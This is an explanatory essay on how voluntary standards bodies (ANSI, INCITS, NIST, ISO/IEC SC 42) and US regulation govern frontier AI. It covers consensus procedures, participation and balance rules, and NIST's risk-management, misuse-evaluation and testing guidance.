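# Voluntary standards bodies and regulation in the governance of frontier AI

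## What standards bodies are, and how a standard differs from a regulation

A voluntary standard is a technical document that companies need not follow unless a law or contract requires it. Standards specify the dimensions of plugs and the format of image files, and since the late 2010s committees have been writing them for artificial intelligence (AI) as well. Three American organizations matter most in this work. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit body, oversees the national system. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) writes standards for computing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, does measurement research and publishes advice. None of them can fine an AI developer or stop it from releasing a model. Any effect they have on the risks of advanced AI therefore depends on companies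 choosing to follow a document, customers asking for it, or lawmakers making it binding.

### Standards, guidelines and regulations

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard by how people produce it as well as by what it contains. It sets out rules or guidance for repeated use, its writers must reach consensus on the text, and a recognized body must approve it. This is the usual definition, and NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) uses it too.

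Unlike a standard, a guideline needs neither consensus nor approval, so an agency can write and publish one on its own authority. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a slide presentation from March 2026, distinguishes the voluntary guidelines that federal agencies regularly produce from standards in this way. The difference is easy to miss in practice. NIST developed its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 through an open process with a great deal of outside comment, and it reads much like a standard, but it is a guideline because NIST issued it alone.

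A regulation is a rule that a public authority makes under its legal powers. It binds everyone it covers, and breaking it carries a penalty. Conformity assessment is any way of showing that a product or organization meets a standard's requirements. The simplest form is a company's own declaration. Other forms are laboratory tests, audits, and certification by an outside body.

A bathroom socket in an American home involves all of these except the guideline. The National Fire Protection Association, a private American non-profit, publishes the National Electrical Code and revises it every three years. The code requires bathroom sockets in homes to have a ground-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the power within a fraction of a second when about five thousandths of an ampere leaks from the circuit, as happens when current runs through a person. Despite its name, the code is a standard,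 and it has no legal force until a state or city adopts it into building law, sometimes with amendments and sometimes in an old edition. An electrician who then leaves the device out breaks the law. A laboratory has tested the device against a separate product standard, and a local inspector checks the wiring.

When a legislature or agency adopts a standard, it gives the standard legal force without changing the technical requirement. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference when the law cites the standard without reprinting it. A private body writes the requirement, a government makes it compulsory, and a third group checks compliance. Even a well-written standard for frontier AI can exist for years without a government making it compulsory or anyone checking compliance.

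Most standards are never made mandatory. NIST expected regulators to require some AI standards but thought that most would have an effect only if organizations found them usable enough to adopt voluntarily. It saw advantages in voluntary standards because they can change faster as technology changes and let adopters fit the requirements to their own circumstances. NIST also acknowledged that most standards bodies do not track the effects of their standards after publication. They can count downloads and sales, but those are poor evidence that anyone has implemented a standard and even weaker evidence that it has made anything safer.

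### ANSI, INCITS and NIST

ANSI accredits the procedures of organizations that write standards, called standards developing organizations (SDOs), and approves their finished documents as American National Standards. It does not write standards itself. To qualify, a developer must meet ANSI's requirements for openness, balance, consensus and due process, which are detailed rules on who may take part and how they vote. Approval is a judgement about how a document was developed and does not certify that its technical content is right. If ANSI approved a standard on AI risk, that would indicate that the developer had given interested parties a fair hearing, but it would not show whether following the standard makes a model less dangerous.

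Hundreds of SDOs operate in the United States, and most have no interest in AI. ANSI calls this a "multiple-path approach", in which a standard's relevance depends on market or social need and a sound process, regardless of who developed it. No organization therefore has a monopoly on AI standards. An ANSI affiliate, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), accredits the laboratories and certifiers that carry out conformity assessment.

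INCITS is an ANSI-accredited developer of information technology standards. In the early 1960s, a committee that later became INCITS produced ASCII, the code that let computers from different makers exchange text. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies, runs its secretariat. The American project for a standard on frontier AI risk, which began in 2026, is part of this private system.

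NIST, by contrast, is part of the Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901, as the National Bureau of Standards, to give the country reliable weights and measures, and it still works on measurement, in fields from atomic clocks to software. Congress has given it no power to license, inspect or punish AI developers. Its Federal Information Processing Standards are compulsory, but they apply to the computer systems of federal agencies, not to how a private company builds a model.

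NIST's staff sit on standards committees alongside everyone else, and NIST describes government agencies as one set of stakeholders among many. It says it contributes research before a standard exists, expertise while a committee writes it, and tools to help people apply it afterwards. It also coordinates the federal government's participation in AI standards work. NIST can still have considerable influence, because a committee with no agreed way to measure something will tend to use the method that a national laboratory has already worked out.

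### ISO, IEC and SC 42

Much of the general standards work on AI happens internationally. ISO is a federation of national bodies, and ASQ's *What is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI)?* explains that a single "member body" represents each country. ANSI describes IEC, which covers electrical and electronic technology, as a non-governmental organization of national committees. ISO and IEC run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, which set up a subcommittee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), in 2017.

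ANSI is the sole American representative in ISO and, through its US National Committee, in IEC. It accredits Technical Advisory Groups, panels of American experts who decide the national position on each subject, and the panel for SC 42 is the AI committee of INCITS (ANSI, 2024). An engineer at an AI company who wants to change a draft in SC 42 must first persuade the other members of that committee. The committee's agreed view becomes the position of the United States, which has one vote, like every other participating country. American standards developers can also adopt an international standard as a national one.

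Not every country organizes its side this way. According to NIST, the United States relies far more on the private sector than the European Union or China does, and some governments direct the writing of particular standards and pay for their delegations. NIST argued that this gives those governments more leverage to use standards for industrial and geopolitical ends. The difference in structure is real, though NIST has a stake in the comparison because part of its job is to promote the American approach abroad.

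SC 42 had published 28 documents by June 2024 and had 33 more in preparation. They include a vocabulary of AI terms (ISO/IEC 22989), guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894) and the subcommittee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which sets out the processes an organization should run but not the results its products must reach. A company could follow much of this material conscientiously and still not know how dangerous its model was. By NIST's count, only three of the published documents and four of those in preparation dealt mainly with measurement. None covered measuring the effects of deployed AI systems on society.

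The balance has since shifted somewhat. In its March 2026 presentation, NIST listed SC 42 projects it was contributing to, on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), the risks of generative AI, a common format for reporting AI incidents, and schemes for conformity assessment. These are closer to what a regulator of advanced models would want.

### The 1995 Act and Circular A-119

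The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, signed in March 1996, requires US federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies, instead of writing their own. An agency may decline to use a consensus standard if doing so would be inconsistent with the law or otherwise impractical, but it must explain its decision to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies.

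OMB's Circular A-119 sets out how agencies should apply the act. OMB issued it in 1980, before the act existed, rewrote it in 1998 to fit the new law, and revised it again in 2016. The circular defines a voluntary consensus body as one with openness, balance, due process, an appeals procedure and consensus, which is close to ANSI's own list. It defines "impractical" broadly, so an agency may decline a standard that would fail to serve its programme, is inadequate or inefficient, or is less useful than another.

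These two texts create no duty for private companies and give no agency new power to regulate. They apply when an agency is writing a rule under another statute, or making a purchase, and needs technical requirements. If Congress passed a law on frontier models and left the detail to an agency, the agency would consider an existing consensus standard first. The people who write such a standard today may therefore be drafting part of a future regulation, though the agency would be free to reject a weak standard.

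### Why frontier AI is hard to standardize

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time, whose abilities may create severe risks to public safety, such as a large cyberattack or help with making a biological weapon. Because the term is relative, a model can leave the frontier without changing, so legislators need a firmer definition. California's 2025 law on frontier developers applies to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The boundary of "AI" is also unsettled. NIST compared four official definitions and remarked that "there is no perfectly crisp, clean distinction".

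The engineers who wrote the requirements for ground-fault interrupters in bathroom sockets knew that the device had to cut the power when current leaked, so they could set a numerical limit that any competent laboratory could check. A general-purpose AI model, by contrast, has no single function. The same model drafts contracts, writes software and answers questions about chemistry, and its users find applications that the developer never planned. The harm also depends on the setting, since a model that only answers questions poses different dangers from the same model with access to a company's network.

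Standards writers distinguish "horizontal" standards, which apply across industries, from "vertical" ones, which apply to a single sector such as medicine. Horizontal standards seem to suit frontier models, though NIST observed that sectors often need to adjust them. It also observed that AI standards often have to cover how people and institutions behave around a system, as well as the system itself. Both the sector adjustments and this behavior are hard to reduce to a number that a laboratory can check.

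NIST warned that a standard written before the underlying research is ready may be "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". Its 2024 plan sorted topics by their readiness for standards work. Terminology and many testing methods were urgent and ready, although some sub-topics needed more study first. Test datasets and conformity assessment needed more research, and techniques for explaining why a model produced a given output needed foundational work. The March 2026 presentation repeated this ranking.

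Waiting also has a drawback, because a standard that arrives after the technology has moved on is useless. NIST thought that existing procedures "may well struggle to keep up" with AI, and suggested guidelines and technical reports as a faster substitute with less thorough agreement behind them. One current example concerns "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice of 24 November, opened a draft on the subject to public comment until 22 February 2027. The result will be a guideline, which takes less time to produce than a standard.

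AI also lacks the pressure for compatibility that helps standards succeed elsewhere. NIST noted that communications equipment has to be compatible, while AI systems often work without any shared interface, and that AI standards have therefore tended to trail the technology. A phone maker that ignores radio standards has a phone that cannot connect to the network, but a developer that ignores a risk management standard still has a working model to sell, so it needs some other reason to comply.

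### One federal testing centre, three names

The federal government's centre for testing advanced AI is part of NIST and has changed its name twice. NIST established it in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) to continue work started under President Biden's October 2023 executive order. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (ARI, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). NIST confirmed that the centre would stay in NIST and be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing.

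The centre's third name came from an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in executive branch usage. By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name the NSA (2026) used in a joint announcement that month. The centre's mission, as stated in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still relies on voluntary agreements with developers and on helping industry write voluntary standards.

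The new term is easy to misread because in the industry "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The order's definition, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), refers to the existing definition of artificial intelligence in federal law. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set, so it includes spam filters. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

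The order covers agencies' correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutes. It does not bind private standards developers such as INCITS, or ISO and IEC, whose standards still refer to artificial intelligence. Giella found both the old and new terms on the websites of several federal departments, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the old term. A NIST guideline on "SI systems" and an SC 42 standard on "AI systems" may therefore cover the same models.

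## How a consensus standard is written and approved

An American standards developer can write the text of an American National Standard itself or adopt an international body's text unchanged. INCITS is writing its own text for a proposed standard on frontier AI risk, after earlier adopting ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI. ANSI approved that adoption on 29 July 2024 and announced it four days later in its weekly bulletin, *Standards Action* (2024).

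### From proposal to draft

Both routes fall under the *Essential Requirements*, the procedural rules that ANSI (2025) imposes on every developer it accredits. The 2025 edition still applied in 2026, when ANSI (2026) gave developers until 9 March to confirm that they complied with it.

A new standard begins as a project proposal. At INCITS, a technical committee can draft the proposal, but it needs approval from the Executive Board, a group of member organizations that oversees more than 40 such committees. INCITS then sends ANSI a notice through the Project Initiation Notification System (PINS), and ANSI publishes it. In the notice, INCITS explains why the project is needed, whom the standard is likely to affect and which kinds of organization will vote on it.

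The public has 30 days to respond. If someone objects in writing that the project duplicates or conflicts with another American standard, the developer must try to bring the affected groups together within 90 days of the comment deadline. The developer cannot release a draft for public review until that discussion ends, so an objection can delay the project. The outcome does not bind the developer, which can then proceed despite the objection.

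The technical committee then writes the text, mostly out of public view. Under INCITS's *Organization, Policies and Procedures* (2021), outsiders can see a draft only during the public review period. A committee can make many of its other papers public by a two-thirds vote, but not its drafts. INCITS's *Announcements* lists proposed changes to these rules, with comments due by 2 January 2026, so some details may now differ.

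### Who votes, and the limit on any one interest

ANSI calls the group that votes on a standard the consensus body. The standard's developer sorts the body's members into interest categories and seeks a balance among them. The categories must include at least producers, users and general interest, if those are relevant. ANSI has traditionally considered the body balanced if no category holds more than one-third of the seats for a safety-related standard, or a majority for any other standard.

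A developer whose consensus body exceeds these limits must try to recruit the missing groups, but it does not have to wait until it succeeds. ANSI also forbids any company or category from dominating the process. It defines dominance as using superior strength or representation to shut out fair consideration of other views, but requires a test for it only if an interested party complains in writing.

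It is unclear whether the one-third limit would apply to frontier AI. ANSI's balance clause does not define "safety-related", and INCITS copies both limits into a footnote without saying which of its standards each one covers. On an ordinary reading, the frontier project qualifies as safety-related, since ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes its subject as "distinct risks to public safety and security". Participants who wanted the stricter limit would have to argue for it, and they would have a good case.

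At INCITS, a committee drafts each AI standard, but the Executive Board is the consensus body for every standard, from AI to the commands that computers send to disk drives. The board has eleven interest categories, three of which are for producers: makers of hardware, makers of software, and makers of both. A one-third limit on each category therefore doesn't limit industry as a whole to one-third. If a board of 30 had ten members in each producer category, no category would exceed the limit, yet producers would cast every vote. Such a board would probably attract a complaint, and ANSI bars standards developers from creating categories to evade the balance rules.

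### Ballot, objections and appeal

Standards developers set their own voting thresholds, within ANSI's rules. ANSI's example requires a majority of the consensus body to vote and two-thirds of the votes, not counting abstentions, to be approvals. On a body of 30, at least 16 members have to vote. If exactly 16 vote and none abstains, 11 approvals are enough.

NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) illustrates the time limits at each step. ANSI accredited NIST's Information Technology Laboratory in 1984 to develop standards on information exchange, so the laboratory must follow the same requirements as INCITS. Its ballots last 30 days and can be extended once, by 15 days. A no vote counts towards the result only if the member gives reasons.

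People outside the consensus body can comment during the public review, which can run alongside the ballot. It lasts 30, 45 or 60 days, depending on how easily the public can get the text. The developer must try to resolve every objection that comes with comments, reply to each objector in writing with reasons, and tell those still unsatisfied that they can appeal. The developer also sends unresolved objections back to the voters, who may change their votes. NIST gives them 30 days. Any substantive change to the text requires another public review.

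A standard can therefore reach consensus in this system even if a minority objects. The minority is entitled to an answer but cannot veto the standard. Finally, the developer submits its record, including any unresolved objections, to ANSI's Board of Standards Review, which decides whether to approve the document as an American National Standard.

Anyone harmed by a procedural decision can appeal, first to the standards developer and then to ANSI. The appellant has to prove the harm. ANSI only requires developers to hear procedural appeals, but these can include a complaint that the committee did not properly consider a technical point. For example, a biosecurity researcher who thinks a draft sets its threshold for dangerous capabilities too high can appeal if the committee ignored their comment. If the committee answered the comment and voted it down, the researcher can appeal only if the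 developer has chosen to hear technical appeals.

INCITS reviews its standards every five years after approval. ANSI also allows "continuous maintenance", under which the developer accepts proposed changes at any time and need not file a new project notice for each revision. That option would suit a fast-moving subject like AI if the committee keeps meeting.

### How the United States adopted ISO/IEC 42001

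ISO/IEC 42001 skipped the American drafting stage. INCITS has a standing policy to adopt every ISO/IEC standard in its field as an identical American standard, under a faster ANSI procedure. The policy applies only if the American advisory group voted for the international text and no claim of conflict with an existing American standard has succeeded. INCITS staff file the project notice, run the public review and answer the comments. The relevant committee usually gets at least 90 days to argue against adoption.

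When INCITS adopts an international standard identically, it cannot change the wording in response to comments. It passes technical comments to the committee to consider when forming future American positions. Anyone in the United States who wanted different wording in ISO/IEC 42001 therefore had to press for it before ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. The American edition, which INCITS (2024) sells as INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (2024), has the same text. When a new international edition appears, INCITS will normally adopt it without the 90-day period for objections, and if ISO and IEC withdraw the standard, INCITS will withdraw its version too.

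The important decisions were made in SC 42, where the INCITS AI committee decides the American vote and comments on each draft. The committee's experts also join the international groups that write the texts. INCITS's *Standards Activity for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* describes their work on a technical report about the benefits of AI systems. A draft international standard needs approval from at least 75% of voting national bodies, and then goes to a confirmation vote with the same threshold (ISO (2024)). The United States can therefore lose a vote in SC 42. But if it votes yes, INCITS policy usually makes the resulting standard an American one as well, so in practice the AI committee decides on the international and American standards together.

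Only American interests may vote on the American position. These include citizens, permanent residents, government bodies, organizations based in the country, and the American branches of foreign companies. A 2024 list of the AI committee's participants includes the American branches of Nokia and Hitachi, as well as Futurewei, the American research company of the Chinese manufacturer Huawei.

### The same steps in federal rulemaking

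The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs most rules that federal agencies make. Its steps resemble ANSI's, as the table shows, but the agency makes the decision and a court can overturn it.

| Step | American National Standard | Federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to begin | The developer approves its own project | A statute must give the agency the power |
| Notice | Project notice, then a call for comments in ANSI's bulletin | Proposed rule in the *Federal Register* |
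| Public comment | 30 to 60 days | Commonly 30 to 60 days |
| Decision | Vote of the consensus body, then ANSI approval | The agency decides |
| Reasons | Written reply to each objector | Published explanation that answers significant comments |
| Challenge | Appeal to the developer, then ANSI, mainly on procedure | Lawsuit over authority, procedure or reasoning |
| Revision | Review every five years at INCITS | No general expiry date; changes usually need a new rulemaking |

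ANSI requires a standards developer to try to satisfy each objector individually, whereas the law lets an agency group comments together and pass over trivial ones. But the agency publishes its reasons, while INCITS does not publish comments or replies. As a result, there may be no public explanation of why a committee chose a particular test for dangerous capabilities.

Judicial review is a larger difference. A court can strike down a federal rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored important evidence or failed to connect its evidence to its decision. Judges can make the agency try again, but they don't write the new rule. No one outside a standards committee has comparable power to make it reconsider a technical objection it rejected for weak reasons.

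However, INCITS could begin a frontier AI project because its members wanted one, whereas an agency cannot make a binding rule on frontier models until it has a statute that covers them. Passing a statute can take longer than everything else in the table.

### How long it takes

Most of the time needed to produce a standard goes into drafting and reaching agreement. Under NIST's procedures, the formal waiting periods total 165 days, even if none overlap: the project notice, the invitation to voters, a 45-day public review held alongside the first ballot, a second ballot and the window for appeals. ISO usually estimates about three years from proposal to publication. SC 42 began work on its vocabulary of AI terms, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2018 and published it in July 2022.

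Even a nearly finished standard can take months to publish. The draft of ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, was cleared for its final stage on 17 October 2024, and the standard was published in July 2025.

American adoption adds several months. ANSI's approval of ISO/IEC 42001 took about seven months. The Information Technology Industry Council's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 5338:2023(2024)* (2024), the American edition of a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, appeared on 9 September 2024, about nine months after the international version. ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 42005:2025(2025)* (2025), on assessing the impact of AI systems, took about four months and appeared on 10 September 2025. These delays matter mainly to agencies and customers that want to cite an American National Standard, since companies can buy the international text in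 the meantime.

Federal rules can take longer still. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the workplace safety and health standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. Workplace safety is a demanding example because OSHA must show that each rule is feasible and often faces lawsuits. Still, its fastest rules took less time than a typical ISO standard.

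Both processes are much slower than AI development. In the seven months between the international publication of ISO/IEC 42001 and its American approval, Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic released Claude 3 and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI released GPT-4o, and Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model. In 2025 Anthropic released new versions of its Opus model in May, August and November. At that rate, it would release about a dozen versions during a three-year standards project.

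ISO/IEC 42001 is less exposed to this problem than a standard for testing models would be, because its requirements do not depend on what any particular model can do. A test for dangerous capabilities could become too easy while the committee was still voting on it. Standards bodies are looking for ways to save time. NIST offers them preliminary texts called zero drafts, and ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) reports on advice for committee members on using AI to work more efficiently. Both could shorten the drafting, but not the time members need to settle a real disagreement.

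### Who takes part, and what it costs

Taking part in an INCITS committee takes money and a great deal of time. Fees vary. *DPP Membership Fees*, for example, lists what INCITS charges for a committee on digital product passports (electronic records about a product). Government bodies and companies with annual revenue above $10 million pay $8,500. Smaller companies and trade unions pay $5,000, while universities, consumer groups and other non-profits pay $2,500. A non-profit that wants to vote on the final text also needs a seat on the Executive Board, for which INCITS charges separately.

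ANSI prohibits "undue financial barriers", and INCITS will consider waiving its fees. Under the 2021 rules, the president of the Information Technology Industry Council, the trade association behind INCITS, makes the final decision on a waiver, and the result is confidential.

Time is probably the greater obstacle. Before it can vote, a new committee member must attend one meeting, pay the fee and attend one of the next two meetings. An organization that misses two meetings out of three gets a warning, and it loses its vote if it misses the next one. A large company can give this work to a full-time standards engineer, but a small non-profit has to take someone off other work, possibly for years.

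The federal government also pays for its seat. NIST announced in a June notice, *Sole Source Membership Procurement* (2026), that it would buy a year's membership from the trade association, covering the Executive Board, the AI committee and the steering committee for SC 42. NIST has no more votes on the board than a software company does.

### Do large companies dominate?

Critics of private standard-setting argue that even when participation is open, the companies that a standard will affect can end up writing the rules for themselves, because they have the strongest reason to attend, the most staff to send and the best knowledge of the technology. Defenders point to the procedures, under which any affected party may join, every organization has one vote, the body developing the standard has to answer objections, and anyone harmed by an unfair procedure can appeal.

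A dispute over the National Electrical Code shows how those protections can fail even when the appeal procedure works as written. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through a building, as an alternative to steel. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit appealed, but the association's board rejected the appeal because, in its view, the steel producers had circumvented the rules but not broken them. The plastics company then sued one of the steel producers under antitrust law, and in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court held that the producer was not immune from liability.

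INCITS would be harder for one company to pack. Each business gets a single vote, and on the Executive Board a company shares that vote with any subsidiary it controls. Consultants must declare that no other voting member is paying for their participation. These rules prevent one company from buying a majority, but many companies with similar interests could still form one.

The available membership data point towards that second possibility. The 2024 participant list on INCITS's committee page, *Artificial Intelligence*, names 42 organizations. At least 26 are businesses, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia and IBM. Five are federal bodies and two are universities. One, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, is a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, including those from AI. The list includes no trade union or consumer group. It is incomplete, since it omits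 Google even though INCITS's *AI* names a Google employee as the committee's vice chair.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are also missing. If they were absent in 2024, the committee consisted largely of established technology companies and their customers, with few of the developers that a frontier standard would cover. That weakens the charge that frontier developers were writing their own rules, but it also suggests that the committee lacked some of the people who knew the most about the models. The June 2026 invitation to join the frontier project may have changed the membership considerably.

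The Executive Board matters more, because it casts the deciding vote. INCITS's own call for members, which ANSI printed in August 2024, lists ten of the board's eleven interest categories as underrepresented, including users, government, universities and the general interest. The exception is companies that make both hardware and software. In May 2024 the board's chair came from Microsoft and its vice chair from Amazon Web Services, according to INCITS's *EB*. The call gives no numbers, so the producers' exact share is unknown. ANSI's rules require an unbalanced board to advertise for new members, but in doing so INCITS also acknowledged that open membership had not produced balance.

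None of this proves that companies have weakened an AI standard. That would take evidence of what members proposed, who opposed it and how the text changed, and INCITS keeps most of those records internal. ANSI does require developers to give the names and interest categories of the consensus body's members to any interested party who asks.

More public money is one possible remedy. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes a central role for government AI safety institutes in several parallel routes to a standard, partly because they have their own technical staff. Government experts could supply knowledge that non-profits cannot afford and that companies have reasons to present selectively. But they would still need to persuade the companies that hold the other votes on the INCITS board.

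## NIST's guidance, measurement work and draft standards

NIST can influence a standard long before the INCITS Executive Board votes on it. It publishes guidelines that companies can use immediately and works out ways to measure AI systems. Since 2025 it has also been drafting texts for standards committees to develop.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

The best known of the guidelines is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, released on 26 January 2023 for any organization that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists 72 outcomes under them. One test of how much the framework settles is the case of a developer about to release a general-purpose model that writes software, answers biology questions and can work for hours without supervision.

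Under "govern", the developer sets written rules for who tests the model, who can delay the release, how staff report concerns and how it checks data and software from suppliers. NIST wants senior executives to take responsibility for decisions about risk. It does not require the person who can stop a release to be independent of the people who profit from it.

Under "map", the developer describes who will use the model, for what purposes, and who could be harmed. The list of uses and harms is fairly short for a bank's loan-scoring system, but for a general-purpose model it might include hacking, bad medical advice and help with growing a pathogen, and it could still omit a use that customers invent later. The developer also records how much risk it will accept (its risk tolerance), but NIST does not suggest a level.

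Under "measure", the developer chooses tests for the risks on its list, starting with the most serious, and notes any risk it cannot measure. Some assessors should be people who did not build the system, though they can be the company's own employees. Suppose the model breaks into 12 of 40 simulated computer networks. The framework has no pass mark for that result. It also does not specify how well defended the networks should be or how much time the model should get, so the developer might have obtained a lower score from the same model by stopping the test earlier.

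Under "manage", the developer decides what to do about the result. It can reduce the risk by blocking requests for help with hacking, transfer some of it through insurance or contracts, avoid it by cancelling the release, or accept it. It also plans how to monitor the model, respond to incidents and shut the model down. NIST says that development and deployment should stop where catastrophic risks are present, until the organization can manage them, but the developer judges whether such risks are present.

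Two companies could therefore get the same score and both follow the framework, even if only one releases its model. NIST chose this flexibility because no single threshold would suit both a spam filter and a frontier model. Many companies like it too. In a 2026 talk at an ANSI summit, NIST's head of AI standards quoted praise for the agency from companies' submissions to the White House (Schlenoff (2026), in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*). One of these companies, Schneider Electric, valued letting developers assess their own risks. For frontier AI, this self-assessment is also the framework's main weakness, because the developer sets the limit and then decides whether it has stayed within it.

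In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 NIST still described the revision as in progress on its website. The deletions would affect the core of the framework, since one of the six categories under "govern" concerns workforce diversity, but they would not add a test or a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

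### Generative AI, misuse and monitoring

NIST publishes profiles that adapt the framework to particular technologies and settings. It released the final profile for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024. The profile covers 12 risks that generative models create or worsen, including confident false statements, help with chemical or biological weapons, and new kinds of cyberattack, and suggests just over 200 actions for managing them. A developer that used the profile would be less likely to overlook a known danger, but would still choose the actions that suited its own goals and priorities. A second profile, for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids, was still a concept note in April 2026, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page.

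NIST AI 800-1 deals more directly with frontier AI. The centre now called CAISI, then AISI, released a first draft in July 2024. It covers "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could help an attacker as well as an ordinary user. Under the draft, the developer first describes who might misuse the model and how, in what are called threat profiles, and then estimates how much the model would help that person compared with the other models and digital tools already available. Later steps cover protecting the model from theft, testing it and dealing with misuse after release.

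Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond existing tools. A model that repeats what a search engine already finds adds little, even if the information itself is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), a non-profit founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supported this approach and asked AISI to name it explicitly. It had reservations about AISI's advice that developers share their methods and results and document their tests in enough detail for others to reproduce them. The Forum said that publishing too much could help people get around safeguards, and that published questions could end up in later models' training data and make the test unreliable. As a compromise, it proposed publishing only some of the questions.

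That compromise is reasonable for test questions, but outsiders would have to trust the developer, or an assessor with private access, about the hidden part. The draft also described methods for evaluating safeguards as "nascent" and acknowledged that isolated tests cannot easily show how likely or severe real-world harm would be.

AISI issued a second draft in January 2025 that adopted the term "marginal risk" and added guidance on biological and cyber misuse. The document was still a draft when AISI became CAISI that June. NIST's November 2026 guidance on measuring uplift, SP 2400-801, addresses a closely related question and is an initial draft.

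In March 2026 NIST published NIST AI 800-4, a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment. Monitoring can reveal uses and failures that nobody thought to test for before release, and a general-purpose model will have many of these.

### Zero drafts

NIST writes zero drafts to hand over to other organizations, whereas it can keep a guideline indefinitely. It began the zero drafts pilot in March 2025 in response to two needs that are hard to reconcile. People working on AI standards kept telling NIST that some standards were needed urgently, and that committees needed advice from many people who do not normally take part.

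As NIST describes the process, it first proposes topics and asks the public which to prioritize and how broad each should be. For each topic it selects, it publishes a concept paper or outline and invites comments. It then writes a full draft and revises it through further rounds of comment. Finally, it submits the result to a standards developer as a proposal for a new project. Anyone can comment by email without joining a committee or paying a fee, and the comments, unlike those sent to INCITS, become part of the public record.

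NIST plans to send its text on testing to the INCITS AI committee. If the committee agrees, it will propose the text to SC 42 as an international project. SC 42 can decline the text or change it heavily, and NIST expects to have no more influence then than any other contributor.

So far the pilot has not been especially quick. NIST took about 16 months to produce its first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, which it released in July 2026 with comments due by 16 September. A standards committee then has to do its own work. The time NIST spent may still be worthwhile if the committee would otherwise have had the same arguments later, but no zero draft has yet gone through the whole process to test this.

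The documentation draft contains templates for describing datasets and models to the public, which list the fields that a developer should or could fill in. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) notes that the templates could be a useful start for organizations that cannot afford to design their own. They could also help outsiders compare frontier models. If every developer reported its safety tests under the same headings, a reader could easily see which company had left one blank, although the template could not force that company to run the missing test.

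### Testing a model with no fixed purpose

The pilot's other text concerns testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). People often use the four words interchangeably, so NIST's *Outline* (2025) begins by distinguishing them.

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that summarizes patients' records. Verification checks whether the system matches the specification the hospital gave the supplier. Validation checks whether it meets the needs of the doctors who will use it. Testing is one way to do either. It follows a fixed, repeatable procedure with a measurable result, such as counting how many known allergies the system omits from its summaries of 500 sample records. Evaluation is the general term for all of this, and it also includes methods other than testing, such as interviewing the doctors.

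Validation is especially difficult for a general-purpose model because the evaluator has to know what the system is for. The developer rarely sees everything that resellers and customers do with the model, and customers, who know their own purposes, cannot examine how the developer built it. A sound result may also become outdated if the system or its surroundings change.

NIST also warned that formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, is not generally possible for large models. Evaluators have to estimate failure rates instead. If a model refuses a dangerous request in all 300 trials, they can say with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 1% of the time. At a failure rate just under 1%, a service that received a million such requests would comply with nearly 10,000. This estimate is valid only if the trials resemble real requests, and attackers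 search for unusual wording that works.

NIST's planned standard would help an organization define its objectives, choose suitable methods and report how uncertain the results are. NIST decided not to prescribe methods because they are changing so quickly, but an appendix would list common ones.

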